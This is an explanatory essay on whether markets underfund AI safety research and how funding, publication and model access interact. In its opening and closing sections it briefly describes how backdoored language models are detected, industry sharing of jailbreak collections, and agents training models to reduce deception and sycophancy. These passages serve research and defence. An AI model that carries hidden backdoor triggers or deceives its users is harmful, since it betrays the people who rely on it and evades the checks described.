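# Public funding and open access in AI safety research as private investment grows

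## The question and the economics behind it

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Companies now provide most of the money for AI research overall and hold the most capable models, so what the rest of the world learns about the risks depends a good deal on what a few firms choose to pay for and share. Whether that leaves society with too little safety research is partly an empirical question and partly one of economic theory. Economists have long had an account of why markets produce too little of certain things, such as lighthouses and national defence, and some AI scientists and policy researchers think the same applies to safety.

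Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, released on 4 February 2026, is a useful first case. A backdoor here is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase, then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is poor at catching backdoors because the tester does not know the phrase.

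The researchers found three signs of a backdoor. First, the trigger draws the model's attention (the mechanism that sets which parts of a prompt most affect the next word) almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the model's usual variety of possible answers narrows to the one the attacker chose. Second, the model tends to memorise the examples used to poison it, and certain formatting markers can make it output fragments of them, including the trigger. Third, a partial or garbled version of the trigger often works too, so there is less to search. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how well they fit these signs. Microsoft tested it on open models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors that the researchers had planted, and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger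 produces one fixed response.

Microsoft paid for this work. It presumably benefits, since it hosts models for its customers, but so do competing firms that paid nothing and anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. Anyone can read how the scanner works, including people who plant backdoors and want to know what it looks for. But the scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a proprietary model only through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers, cannot run the check themselves.

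### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates rivalry with a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it. It illustrates non-excludability with a streetlight, because if Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Paul Samuelson usually gets the credit for the modern theory, but his 1954 definition used only rivalry. Richard Musgrave added excludability, and *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the Crystallization of the Standard Rationale for Public Goods* argues that the usual understanding of public goods owes a lot to him. Combining the two properties gives four types of goods.

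| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: a grain of rice; an hour on an AI chip | Club good: a film in a cinema; warnings about model flaws that member companies share only with one another |
| Not excludable | Common-pool good: fish in the sea; a published set of test questions for AI models | Public good: national defence; a published method for detecting backdoors |

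Chip time is a private good, since two teams cannot use the same hour. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) puts research funding and specialised talent in the same category.

The club in the table exists. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the companies in this industry-supported non-profit have exchanged, among other things, collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They do so confidentially, under an agreement of March 2025. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One member's use of a jailbreak collection takes nothing from another, and a university laboratory is outside the door. *Beyond Private or Public* puts large language models themselves in much the same place: *Beyond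 Private or Public* (2025) points out that one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user, while its owner can restrict access. (That is a little generous. Every answer uses some chip time, and chip time is rivalrous.)

The common-pool example is the least obvious of the four. Every developer can access a published set of test questions, but training on the questions, unlike reading them, uses up their value as a test. A model trained on them may score well whatever its real ability, and the scores become less informative for everyone as more models are trained this way.

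These labels can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners. Law matters too, because a barrier does little unless courts enforce it. The usual account treats scientific ideas as public goods, except when they are patented, but this describes ideas that have already been disclosed. Before publication, a company can keep a finding to itself for as long as its security holds and its staff stay quiet.

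A good can be public no matter who provides it, so Microsoft's published method is a public good even though a company paid for it. An idea can also be public when the objects that embody it are private, as with the idea of a steam engine and any actual steam engine. Likewise, the backdoor method is public, but the chips and model files needed to apply it are not.

Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety "a global public good" in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A world in which AI systems do not cause disasters is a public good because no one can exclude others from its benefits. Whether the knowledge that helps bring about such a world is also a public good depends on what its owners do with it. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety itself from the tools for providing it. They accept that some of these tools may be rivalrous or excludable,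 but expect most restrictions on research knowledge to be temporary.

### Why a market might produce too little

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Standard examples are factory smoke, which is harmful, and a honey producer's bees, which help the orchard next door by pollinating it for free. In research, a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for the work is called a spillover. Microsoft's backdoor scanner came partly from a spillover, since its researchers built on Anthropic's earlier demonstration that a language model could carry a dormant backdoor that a range of safety training methods failed to remove.

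People who receive spillovers have a reason to free-ride, which means using a good that others paid for and contributing less because they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-person example. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth having. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing.

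Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does. If she contributes, he gets 100 by keeping it and 25 by contributing. If she does not, he gets 0 by keeping it and loses 50 by contributing. Sally reasons the same way, so neither contributes and there is no station. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The result is underprovision, which means that less of a good is provided than its total value to everyone would justify.

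The same argument applies if Bob and Sally are two AI companies and the station is a backdoor detector. Blomquist and colleagues argue that, for AI safety in general, the developer bears the cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. But the result depends on the numbers in the example and on what the example leaves out, and much of the disagreement about AI safety research is about these assumptions.

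If Bob values the station at 200, he will build it alone and come out 50 ahead, and Sally's free ride does no damage. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call actors in this position a privileged group, and they suggest that powerful states might form one for AI safety. If Bob can instead scramble the signal, he can charge Sally for listening, so the station may well get built. But anyone who cannot pay hears nothing, even though one more listener would cost nothing. The example also rests on the assumption that the broadcast harms nobody.

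### What counts as safety research, and who pays for it

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research, found no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research and had to write its own definition. This is one reason to treat any count of safety papers as an estimate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews mostly peer-reviewed work and disputes the idea that the field is only about human extinction. Much of the research it covers concerns practical faults in current systems.

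AI safety research can produce an interpretability method, which lets researchers trace what happens inside a model, such as which of its parts respond to a trigger phrase. It can also produce a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. A theoretical result could be a proof that a system with a certain design will never take an action outside a permitted set.

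To an economist, these are rather different goods. Any competent reader can use the proof without further resources. Using the interpretability method, like using the backdoor scanner, requires access to a model's internals. The test may have to be kept secret, because its questions lose their value once developers train on them and because a detailed test of weapons knowledge can contain some of that knowledge.

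The line between safety research and ordinary product work is also blurred. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in quality. For example, a company that stops its chatbot from making things up makes the product both safer and easier to sell, and could classify the expense as either safety research or product development.

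Four kinds of payer support the work:

- Companies pay for research by their own staff and sometimes by outsiders.
- Governments pay through grants and through their own agencies and laboratories.
- Philanthropic funders, meaning foundations and individual donors, give money without expecting a product in return.
- Universities pay with salaries, students' time and computers.

Much of a university's money may have originally come from one of the other three, so there can be several correct answers to who paid for a given paper.

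### Paying, reading and checking

Arguments about "open" or "public" research often conflate three things: public funding (who pays), open publication (who may read the results), and model access (who can do or check the work). Any one of them can exist without the other two.

Publication, public funding and access to models can each occur without the other two. A company paid for the backdoor scanner and anyone can read the method, but outsiders cannot apply it to proprietary models. Taxpayers pay for classified research, but the results stay secret and the work gives outsiders no more access to models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has released for anyone to run, study and change. Doing so requires no grant and creates no obligation to publish.

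Access to AI models ranges from sending prompts through an API to inspecting the weights directly. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a step in between, requiring the companies that train the most capable models to release small versions of them. Each would take the developer one extra run of distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, and independent researchers could then study its internals freely. The argument draws on Kenneth Arrow's 1962 point that private actors invest too little in ideas that others can copy. The rule would not fund researchers, but it would change who is able to do the research. Its value depends on whether findings about the small model hold for the large one, as the proposal claims they do.

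*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between labs, makes a similar distinction. In its model, publishing capabilities findings, publishing safety findings and enforcing a level of safety effort all have different effects. An inspector who monitors how much computing power a lab devotes to safety may well change what the lab does, but doesn't make any of its findings public.

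It matters which of the three is in short supply, because a scientist needs both an income and access to the model, and having one does not make up for lacking the other. There are four main views. The first is that safety research is a public good, much like Bob and Sally's radio station, and companies will produce too little of it unless somebody else pays. The second is that companies stand to lose enough from unsafe products that they have reason to fund the research themselves. The third is that owners can keep this knowledge private, so the real shortage is of access. The fourth is that some safety findings do harm when they spread, and should stay closed no matter who paid for them.

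## The view that safety research is underprovided

Around 1960, economists argued that research in general is underprovided, and people who worry about AI have mostly borrowed this economic argument. It fits some kinds of safety work much better than others.

### Why firms spend too little on research

Richard Nelson made an early version of this argument in his 1959 article *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Basic research, which is done without a particular product in mind, often proves useful in ways nobody predicted. A firm earns money only from uses within its own business, so it values the research at less than it is worth to society as a whole.

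Nelson concluded from this that if companies already do some basic research, that is a reason to fund more of it, provided that someone outside industry can do the extra work about as cheaply. A profit-seeking company keeps spending on research until the last dollar brings it just one dollar in return. If other people also benefit from that last dollar, it is worth more than a dollar in total, and society would gain from further spending. Nelson did not think this argument was conclusive, because basic research comes in many kinds whose costs are hard to compare. By this reasoning, Microsoft's backdoor scanner suggests that such work can be worth one company's money, but not that there is enough of it.

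A later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, finds that many of the article's points have held up. One has not fully held up, because inventors can and do patent some basic results. The essay describes this as a problem because basic results are most useful when anyone can build on them.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, reached a similar conclusion with a more general argument. He treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why a free market would produce too little of it.

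The first is the risk that a research project will fail, since nobody knows beforehand what it will find. Firms cannot easily insure against failure, because a firm that collects money when a project fails has less reason to make it succeed. A large company can run many small projects and use the profits from some to cover the losses on others, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

The second is that information is hard to own. Arrow's example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Patent law might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose. But another inventor may hear of the result and test chemically related metals, and he too is using the discovery. A patent system that charged him fairly, and then charged whoever benefits from what he finds, would be impossibly complicated. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers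 do not know what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A university team trying to sell an AI company a new way to catch deceptive models would have this problem.

The third reason is that information costs the same to produce whether one person uses it or a million do. Once it exists, the efficient price is the cost of passing it on, which is often close to zero. At that price, nobody recovers the cost of the research. If the owner charges more, or keeps the information secret and profits from using it alone, the research may pay for itself, but fewer people use it. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's confidential jailbreak collections benefit its members, but other developers have to find the same flaws again.

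Arrow expected these problems to be worst for basic research, whose results are used only in other people's research. He concluded that the best allocation would require funding from government or some other body not governed by profit and loss. He was less sure how such a body should decide how much to spend, or how it would get good value. He cited C. J. Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who thought governments centralised decisions too much and were biased against risky projects.

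Arrow's reasons apply equally to research that makes AI models more capable, and companies fund that research without much hesitation. They alone don't explain why safety research in particular would be underprovided. The most plausible explanation is that much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it.

### How much would be enough

Calling safety research underprovided requires a standard for the right amount. Economists usually take this standard from Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public goods. According to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009), the original paper drew strong criticism, but public goods now appear in almost every textbook.

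People buy a private good, such as bread, until one more loaf is worth what it costs. Everyone uses the same unit of a public good at once, so its value is the total of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition is that society should keep producing a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each person) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs to produce).

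In an invented example, five labs can fund safety research, and all of them can use the results whoever pays. Research costing X million dollars in total is worth 40·ln X to each lab and 1,800·ln X to everyone else, also in millions of dollars. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each doubling of X adds the same value, so each extra million adds less than the one before. The marginal benefit of another million is 40/X for each lab and 1,800/X for everyone else.

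Take one lab deciding alone. It pays the full cost of each extra million it spends and counts only its own benefit, so it stops when

40/X = 1, which gives X = 40.

X is the total spending by all five labs. If the others have already spent 30, the lab adds 10, and if they have spent 40, it adds nothing. The total is 40 whether each lab spends 8 or one lab spends it all.

Now suppose the labs agree to a joint budget. They count all five benefits, so the condition becomes

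5 × 40/X = 200/X = 1, which gives X = 200.

Samuelson's condition counts everyone:

(200 + 1,800)/X = 1, which gives X = 2,000.

The labs acting alone therefore spend a fiftieth of the social optimum.

That ratio follows from the invented weights. With a logarithm, the best level of spending equals the sum of the weights of everyone whose benefit is counted, so the ratio is 2,000 divided by 40, or 50. The weight on people outside the labs is by far the most important assumption. If they had no stake, the optimum would be 200 and the labs could reach it by agreement. If value grew with the square root of spending instead of its logarithm, the same weights would give a ratio of 2,500 to one. If the useful ideas ran out quickly, there might be hardly any gap. The example also leaves out any private advantage a lab gets from doing the work itself, such as a better product, which would shrink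 the gap.

The size of a spending gap is a poor guide to how much value is lost by leaving it open. Both increases in spending considered here are worth making, but the first returns far more per dollar. Going from $40 million to $200 million costs $160 million and adds about $3.2 billion in value, or $20 for every dollar spent. Going from $200 million to $2 billion costs $1.8 billion and adds about $4.6 billion, or between $2 and $3 for every dollar spent.

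In this example, a foundation's grants can displace the labs' own spending. If a foundation gives 30 million, the labs need to spend only 10 million to reach the total of 40 million at which they stop, so they cut their spending by 30 million. Total research rises only if the foundation gives more than 40 million. Real companies may not react so precisely, and the research they want may differ from what a foundation would fund.

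### Two failures

The example contains two market failures that discussions of "underinvestment in safety" often treat as one. The first keeps spending at 40 million instead of 200 million. Knowledge spills over to rivals, so each lab wants the research to exist but would like another lab to pay for it. The second keeps spending from rising from 200 million to 2,000 million, because unsafe AI harms third parties. The labs could cooperate perfectly and still stop at 200 million, since another 1,800 million would bring them only about 460 million in benefits.

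A joint research programme deals with spillovers between companies because those that share the results also share the cost. A full merger would do this too, but Arrow argued that a protected monopolist has less reason to innovate than an inventor who can license to competing firms, since some of the monopolist's new profits only replace old ones. Neither arrangement gives the companies a reason to take outsiders' interests into account.

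Liability law works on the harm to outsiders. Suppose that everyone else's 1,800·ln X consists entirely of avoided harm, and that courts make each lab answerable for a fifth of it. Each lab's weight rises from 40 to 400. But the labs still have a reason to wait for one another, so the total rises only to 400. It takes both remedies to reach 2,000:

| Total research, in millions of dollars (invented example) | Labs decide separately | Labs share a budget |
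|---|---|---|
| Labs bear none of the harm to outsiders | 40 | 200 |
| Labs bear all of the harm to outsiders | 400 | 2,000 |

Public funding can reach 2,000 without either, if a government knows the right number and is willing to pay for it. This makes it an attractive remedy, but taxpayers then cover a cost that liability would have put on the companies. The table also assumes that the labs could pay for the harm. A company can't lose more than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, where damages would exceed its assets.

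### What economists have measured

Economists have measured the gap between private and social returns for research in general, though mostly for the first of these failures. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) accounts for two effects of a company's research on other firms. Firms that use similar technology can learn from it, but firms that sell similar products may lose customers. The simple theory leaves out the second effect. If it were larger than the first, companies might do too much research from society's point of view, as in an arms race.

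To tell the two apart, they compared American firms by the technologies the firms patented and the markets they sold in. A chip designer and a phone maker, for example, may work on similar technology without competing for the same customers. They also used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which change the cost of research for reasons unrelated to how promising it is. This helped them separate the effect of research from the effect of, say, a boom that raises everyone's research and sales together. They found that the total return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

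Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with a larger sample and data up to 2015. The gap was wider this time:

| | Firms in sample | Return to the firm | Return to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 705 | 20.7% | 55.0% |
| Lucking and colleagues | 1,985 | 13.6% | 57.7% |

In the newer calculation, the median ratio of a firm's annual output to its stock of past research is about 2.3. A 1 percent increase in that stock raises the firm's own output by 0.015 percent, and an equal increase across technologically similar firms raises it by 0.231 percent. The social return is the sum of these two effects multiplied by that ratio, so spillovers account for about 54 of the 58 percentage points. The private return excludes spillovers but includes the business a firm takes from its rivals. By the same formula,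 business taken from rivals accounts for about 10 of the 14 points.

These numbers are rough because the calculation treats all firms as if they had the same sales, research stock and links to one another. It also assumes, without measuring it, that half of the damage to rivals comes from lower output and half from lower prices. The returns are marginal, so they suggest that another dollar of research would be worth more to society than to the firm, but they don't measure the total shortfall in research spending.

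These estimates fit AI safety loosely at best. The study measures benefits by what companies produce, and preventing a disaster does not necessarily add to any company's sales. For research that protects third parties, the true gap could be much wider than four to one. But an average over nearly 2,000 firms is a poor guide to a handful of AI companies. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches. The leading AI companies build similar models by similar methods, so their spillovers might be large, but this is a guess.

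The results on rivalry suggest that if companies profit from research largely by taking customers from one another, they may do too much research that wins customers and too little that does not. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, allows for this possibility by distinguishing between the wrong amount of research and the wrong mix. He also complains that economists have defined underinvestment poorly and seldom quantified it.

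His complaint still applied to AI twenty years later. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment were lacking.

### The argument applied to AI

Without such studies, people who apply the argument to AI rely on theory, analogy and indirect signs. Blomquist and colleagues rely mostly on analogy. They compare AI safety with climate change, where fossil fuels still dominate despite the damage they do, and with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the world failed to provide enough critical medical supplies or to distribute vaccines fairly. They extend the free-riding argument from companies to countries and research institutions, any of which may hold back in the hope that others will do the work. They say, cautiously, that markets "may under-provide" safety.

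They also see two ways the public-good label could mislead. First, responsibility shared by everybody can become nobody's in particular, and they do not want talk of collective effort to excuse the leading developers. Second, safety and capability are often hard to separate. Some safety measures advance a model's abilities or depend on advanced abilities to work, so a country that shares its safety research may also be sharing something with military uses. The spillover then does some harm as well as good, and a funder who counts only the good will fund too much of the research.

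*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It argues that exploratory safety research is the type most likely to be underprovided. Its example of incremental research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Companies have refined this technique extensively and use it in their main products, so there is little reason to think they neglect it.

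Exploratory work looks different. Some researchers want to build powerful systems in new ways that would allow a mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour. Others study how to get useful work from a model that they do not trust, or work on interpretability. Such projects cost a lot before they yield anything, and the cost is fixed, which means that it does not shrink if the company has fewer customers over which to spread it. If a project succeeds, the result is likely to be an idea or an algorithm, and economists find that spillovers are more common for these than for other kinds of asset. A company would be paying early for something that its competitors could use soon afterwards. This is Arrow's point about basic research, and the article gives it as the standard rationale for public grants. It also suggests compulsory insurance as a way to concentrate the research in one body. (Its author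 works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.)

The article cites several signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks. OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling future systems more capable than humans. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 described leading companies as rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 percent said safety research should have more or much more priority, up from 68 percent the year before.

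In a small experiment within the survey, some respondents saw a description of safety research that included biased AI decisions among its examples, and others saw one without that example. The combined share answering "more" or "much more" did not change, but fewer chose "much more" when the description included bias. The article infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research.

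This evidence suggests a market failure but does not measure one. A company can close a team and continue some of the team's work elsewhere, and experts may want more safety research for reasons unrelated to spillovers. The theoretical argument about exploratory work seems stronger than this evidence.

### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

So far, this section has treated research as a simple total, in which a million dollars from one lab counts as much as a million from another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods do not add up this way. If each farmer on a low-lying island builds a stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so the wall is a weakest-link good. Defence against a single incoming missile is a best-shot good when several batteries fire at it, because one hit is enough.

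Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts global public goods along similar lines. Asteroid defence and knowledge depend on the single best effort, disease eradication on the weakest effort, and climate protection on the combined effort. Others require countries not to do something, such as use nuclear weapons.

AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied this scheme to superintelligent AI. It considered a world in which governments lead the development, which has not happened so far. It classed the technical problem of controlling such a system, taken by itself, as a best-shot good, and expected that some country would seriously try to solve it if there were no race. It considered restraint harder, because each country would be tempted to capture the benefits for itself and would expect its rivals to do the same.

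With companies in the lead, the weakest-link category also becomes relevant. Microsoft's method for detecting backdoors had to be discovered only once, but every developer has to run the scanner on its own models. How much one careless developer matters depends on the harm. If four out of five developers scan for backdoors, their customers are safer, and the fifth developer's customers bear most of the risk. But if the harm is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, anyone looking for that help can go to the developer with the weakest safeguards, and the care taken by the other four does little good.

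A best-shot good can still benefit from having several teams work on it. Arrow pointed out that nobody knows at the start of an investigation which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the less promising ones as results come in. This works best when the teams can see one another's results. If five labs each secretly spend $8 million on the same idea, they spend $40 million in total but may make only $8 million worth of progress.

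Research funding helps with discovery even without the cooperation of the least careful developer, but adoption is harder. According to the taxonomy that AI Impacts reproduces, best-shot goods do not normally raise difficult enforcement problems, while weakest-link goods usually do, and they require universal minimum standards and sometimes financial help for those who cannot meet them. A research grant provides neither, though it might fund a safety check so cheap that even a careless developer has little reason to skip it.

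## The view that companies have reason enough to pay for it

The five labs in the invented example gain from safety research only through results that everyone can use, but real labs also sell products. A bank does not want its customer-service chatbot to promise refunds the bank never offered, so it may pay more for a model that avoids this or switch to a competitor. A lab whose model causes a public accident can lose customers and may bring on regulation that costs more than the research would have. On this view, unsafe models already cost their makers money, and that is reason enough for them to fund the research.

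The AI company Anthropic built its safety policy partly on this idea. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, and hoped that rivals would join it in a "race to the top". Looking back, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a race in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, argues from a formal model that the pursuit of profit "might encourage safety investments by both the provider and the firms". Neither goes as far as the strong version of the view, which holds that companies will do enough unaided.

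The threat of losing customers and the threat of new regulation give labs different incentives. Customers leave the lab whose model failed, so a lab gains by being safer than its rivals. Regulation usually covers the whole industry, so every lab benefits if nobody has the accident that prompts it, but each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. The fear of losing customers doesn't create this free-rider problem.

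### Adding a private benefit to the example

Suppose that safety work also improves the product of the lab that does it, and that this is worth 100·ln x to a lab that spends x million dollars. As before, total spending of X is worth 40·ln X to each lab and 1,800·ln X to everyone else. One more million now brings a lab 40/X through the shared results and 100/x through its better product. If all five labs spend the same amount, X is 5x, and each lab stops when

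40/(5x) + 100/x = 108/x = 1, which gives x = 108 and X = 540.

Samuelson's condition counts everyone's benefit from the shared results:

2,000/(5x) + 100/x = 500/x = 1, which gives x = 500 and X = 2,500.

The shortfall drops from fifty-fold to under five-fold. In dollars it stays at $1,960 million, because the private benefit adds $500 million both to what the labs spend and to what they ought to spend. But it now costs society about $1.9 billion in net value, down from about $5.9 billion in the original example, since the labs do the most valuable research for their own reasons.

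Free-riding between the labs also matters much less. A joint budget would raise the total only from 540 to 700, so nearly all of the remaining gap comes from harm to outsiders. Grants also add more to total spending, because a foundation's gift of 30 million displaces only about 2 million of the labs' own spending here, whereas it displaced all 30 million in the original example.

All this assumes that every dollar both improves the lab's product and adds to the knowledge that protects everyone. Suppose instead that these are separate projects. Each lab spends 100 on its own product, which is the right amount because nobody else has a stake in it. Together the labs spend 40 on shared research when 2,000 would be best, as before. Total spending is again 540, and the best total is again 2,500.

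| Spending in millions of dollars (invented example) | What the labs spend | Best for society |
|---|---|---|
| All safety work does both jobs | 540 | 2,500 |
| Separate projects: product safety | 500 | 500 |
| Separate projects: research that protects everyone | 40 | 2,000 |

The totals alone do not show whether the research that protects outsiders is a fifth or a fiftieth of what is needed. Tassey drew the same distinction, between the wrong amount and the wrong mix, for research in general. Actual safety work lies somewhere in between. Stopping a chatbot from inventing refunds pays for itself. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mostly protects people who are not customers, and passing the test probably sells few subscriptions.

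### What a few large firms can do

The small number of companies at the frontier also supports this view. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups can often provide a shared good when large ones cannot. He called a group privileged if it has a member who values the good enough to provide it alone, like the Bob who values the radio station at 200 and builds it himself.

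The five labs already form such a group in a weak sense, because any one of them would spend 40 million by itself in the original example. Unequal size can raise spending further. Suppose the industry's combined stake in shared results stays at 200·ln X, but one large lab holds 120 of the 200 and the other four hold 20 each. Leaving aside the benefit to its own product, the large lab spends 120 million. The small labs add nothing, since another million would bring them less than it costs. Research triples without any agreement, and the largest firm pays for all of it, a pattern Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

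The large lab may not mind, but 120 is still far below 2,000, and further concentration, even a full merger, could raise the total no higher than 200.

### Tsoy's supply chain

The example also treats the firm that makes a model safer and the firm that suffers when it fails as the same company. Often they are different companies, because many businesses rent a model from a provider and build a service on it. Tsoy models one provider and several competing firms of this kind, and gives the example of travel agencies that use the same model in their customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this harms the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

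The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting data for extra safety training.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy works backwards from the last stage. The AI model makes each sale cheaper, but accidents add some of the cost back. An agency's cost per sale is

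a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's. The cost would be a if safety training were perfect, b sets how expensive the remaining accidents are, and β sets how fast more data prevent them. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the provider's contribution because general safety data suit travel bookings less well than an agency's own. Agencies all benefit from the provider's data but not from each other's.

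In the fourth stage, an agency with lower costs sells more and takes business from its rivals. So in the third stage, each agency has a target level of safety and adds only what is needed to reach it after counting the provider's work. If the target is 10, the agency adds 6 when the provider's work counts for 4 and nothing when it counts for 12.

The agencies generally aim too high to maximise the industry's combined profit, because part of what an agency gains by being safer is business taken from other agencies. Bloom and colleagues measured the same effect for research in general. With five agencies, β set to 1, and a service similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target about 53 percent above the level that maximises industry profit. But travellers also benefit from lower costs, and when the calculation includes that benefit,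 the same target is about 3 percent too low. With fiercer competition, the target can be too high even when travellers are included.

The provider's position is weaker. It gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates in the second stage, after it has already paid for its investment. Suppose the agencies pay a flat subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power. The provider then pays the whole cost of its safety work but receives half of the value. With ρ at 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies are still topping up. The agencies would together pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates alone, so they never make that deal. Tsoy calls this a "collective-action problem", and it is much the same as Bob and Sally's.

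When the agencies top up the provider's investment, its shortfall means that five agencies each pay for work the provider could have done once, but it does not make any chatbot less safe. Safety suffers only once the agencies have stopped adding anything of their own, and in that case strong competition between them pushes the provider's investment back up. Tsoy therefore says only that the provider "may" underinvest.

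A minimum safety standard for the agencies has no effect if they already meet it. If it is above their target, they raise their safety level to comply, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the provider may lead the agencies to do less, but total safety never falls. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in an earlier model that weak regulation could backfire, but their model had only one downstream firm and treated costs and bargaining more simply. In Tsoy's model, the danger is standards so strict that agencies give up on AI or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which no regulator can achieve.

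The model covers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become predictably rarer as developers add training data, and it excludes catastrophic risk. The investment it describes is also closer to routine safety training than to research on problems that nobody yet understands. One of Tsoy's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* had already set aside as a technique that companies do not neglect. The model therefore best supports the view for routine safety training, where the view's critics are least inclined to disagree.

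### Who can do the work most cheaply

Even a company that lacks the incentive to pay for all the research might be the best place to do it, because it has the models, the chips and the staff. Some recent evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to run AI agents that do safety research.

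The agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The score measured how far the method had moved the model from its original result towards a perfect one on three to five tests. The agents could not see the test questions. The scoring program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

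The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on a further test hidden from the agents and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test or revise it. The agents could revise constantly, and their result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which overstates their performance because some high scores are luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine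 what the agents find.

This is weaker evidence of the labs' advantage than it first appears. The main experiments used open-weight models, and the code is public. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost just under $1,000 per fault, not counting chips and monitoring. A well-funded university group could probably afford that.

Researchers outside Anthropic could not have run one of the experiments without the company's permission. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training.

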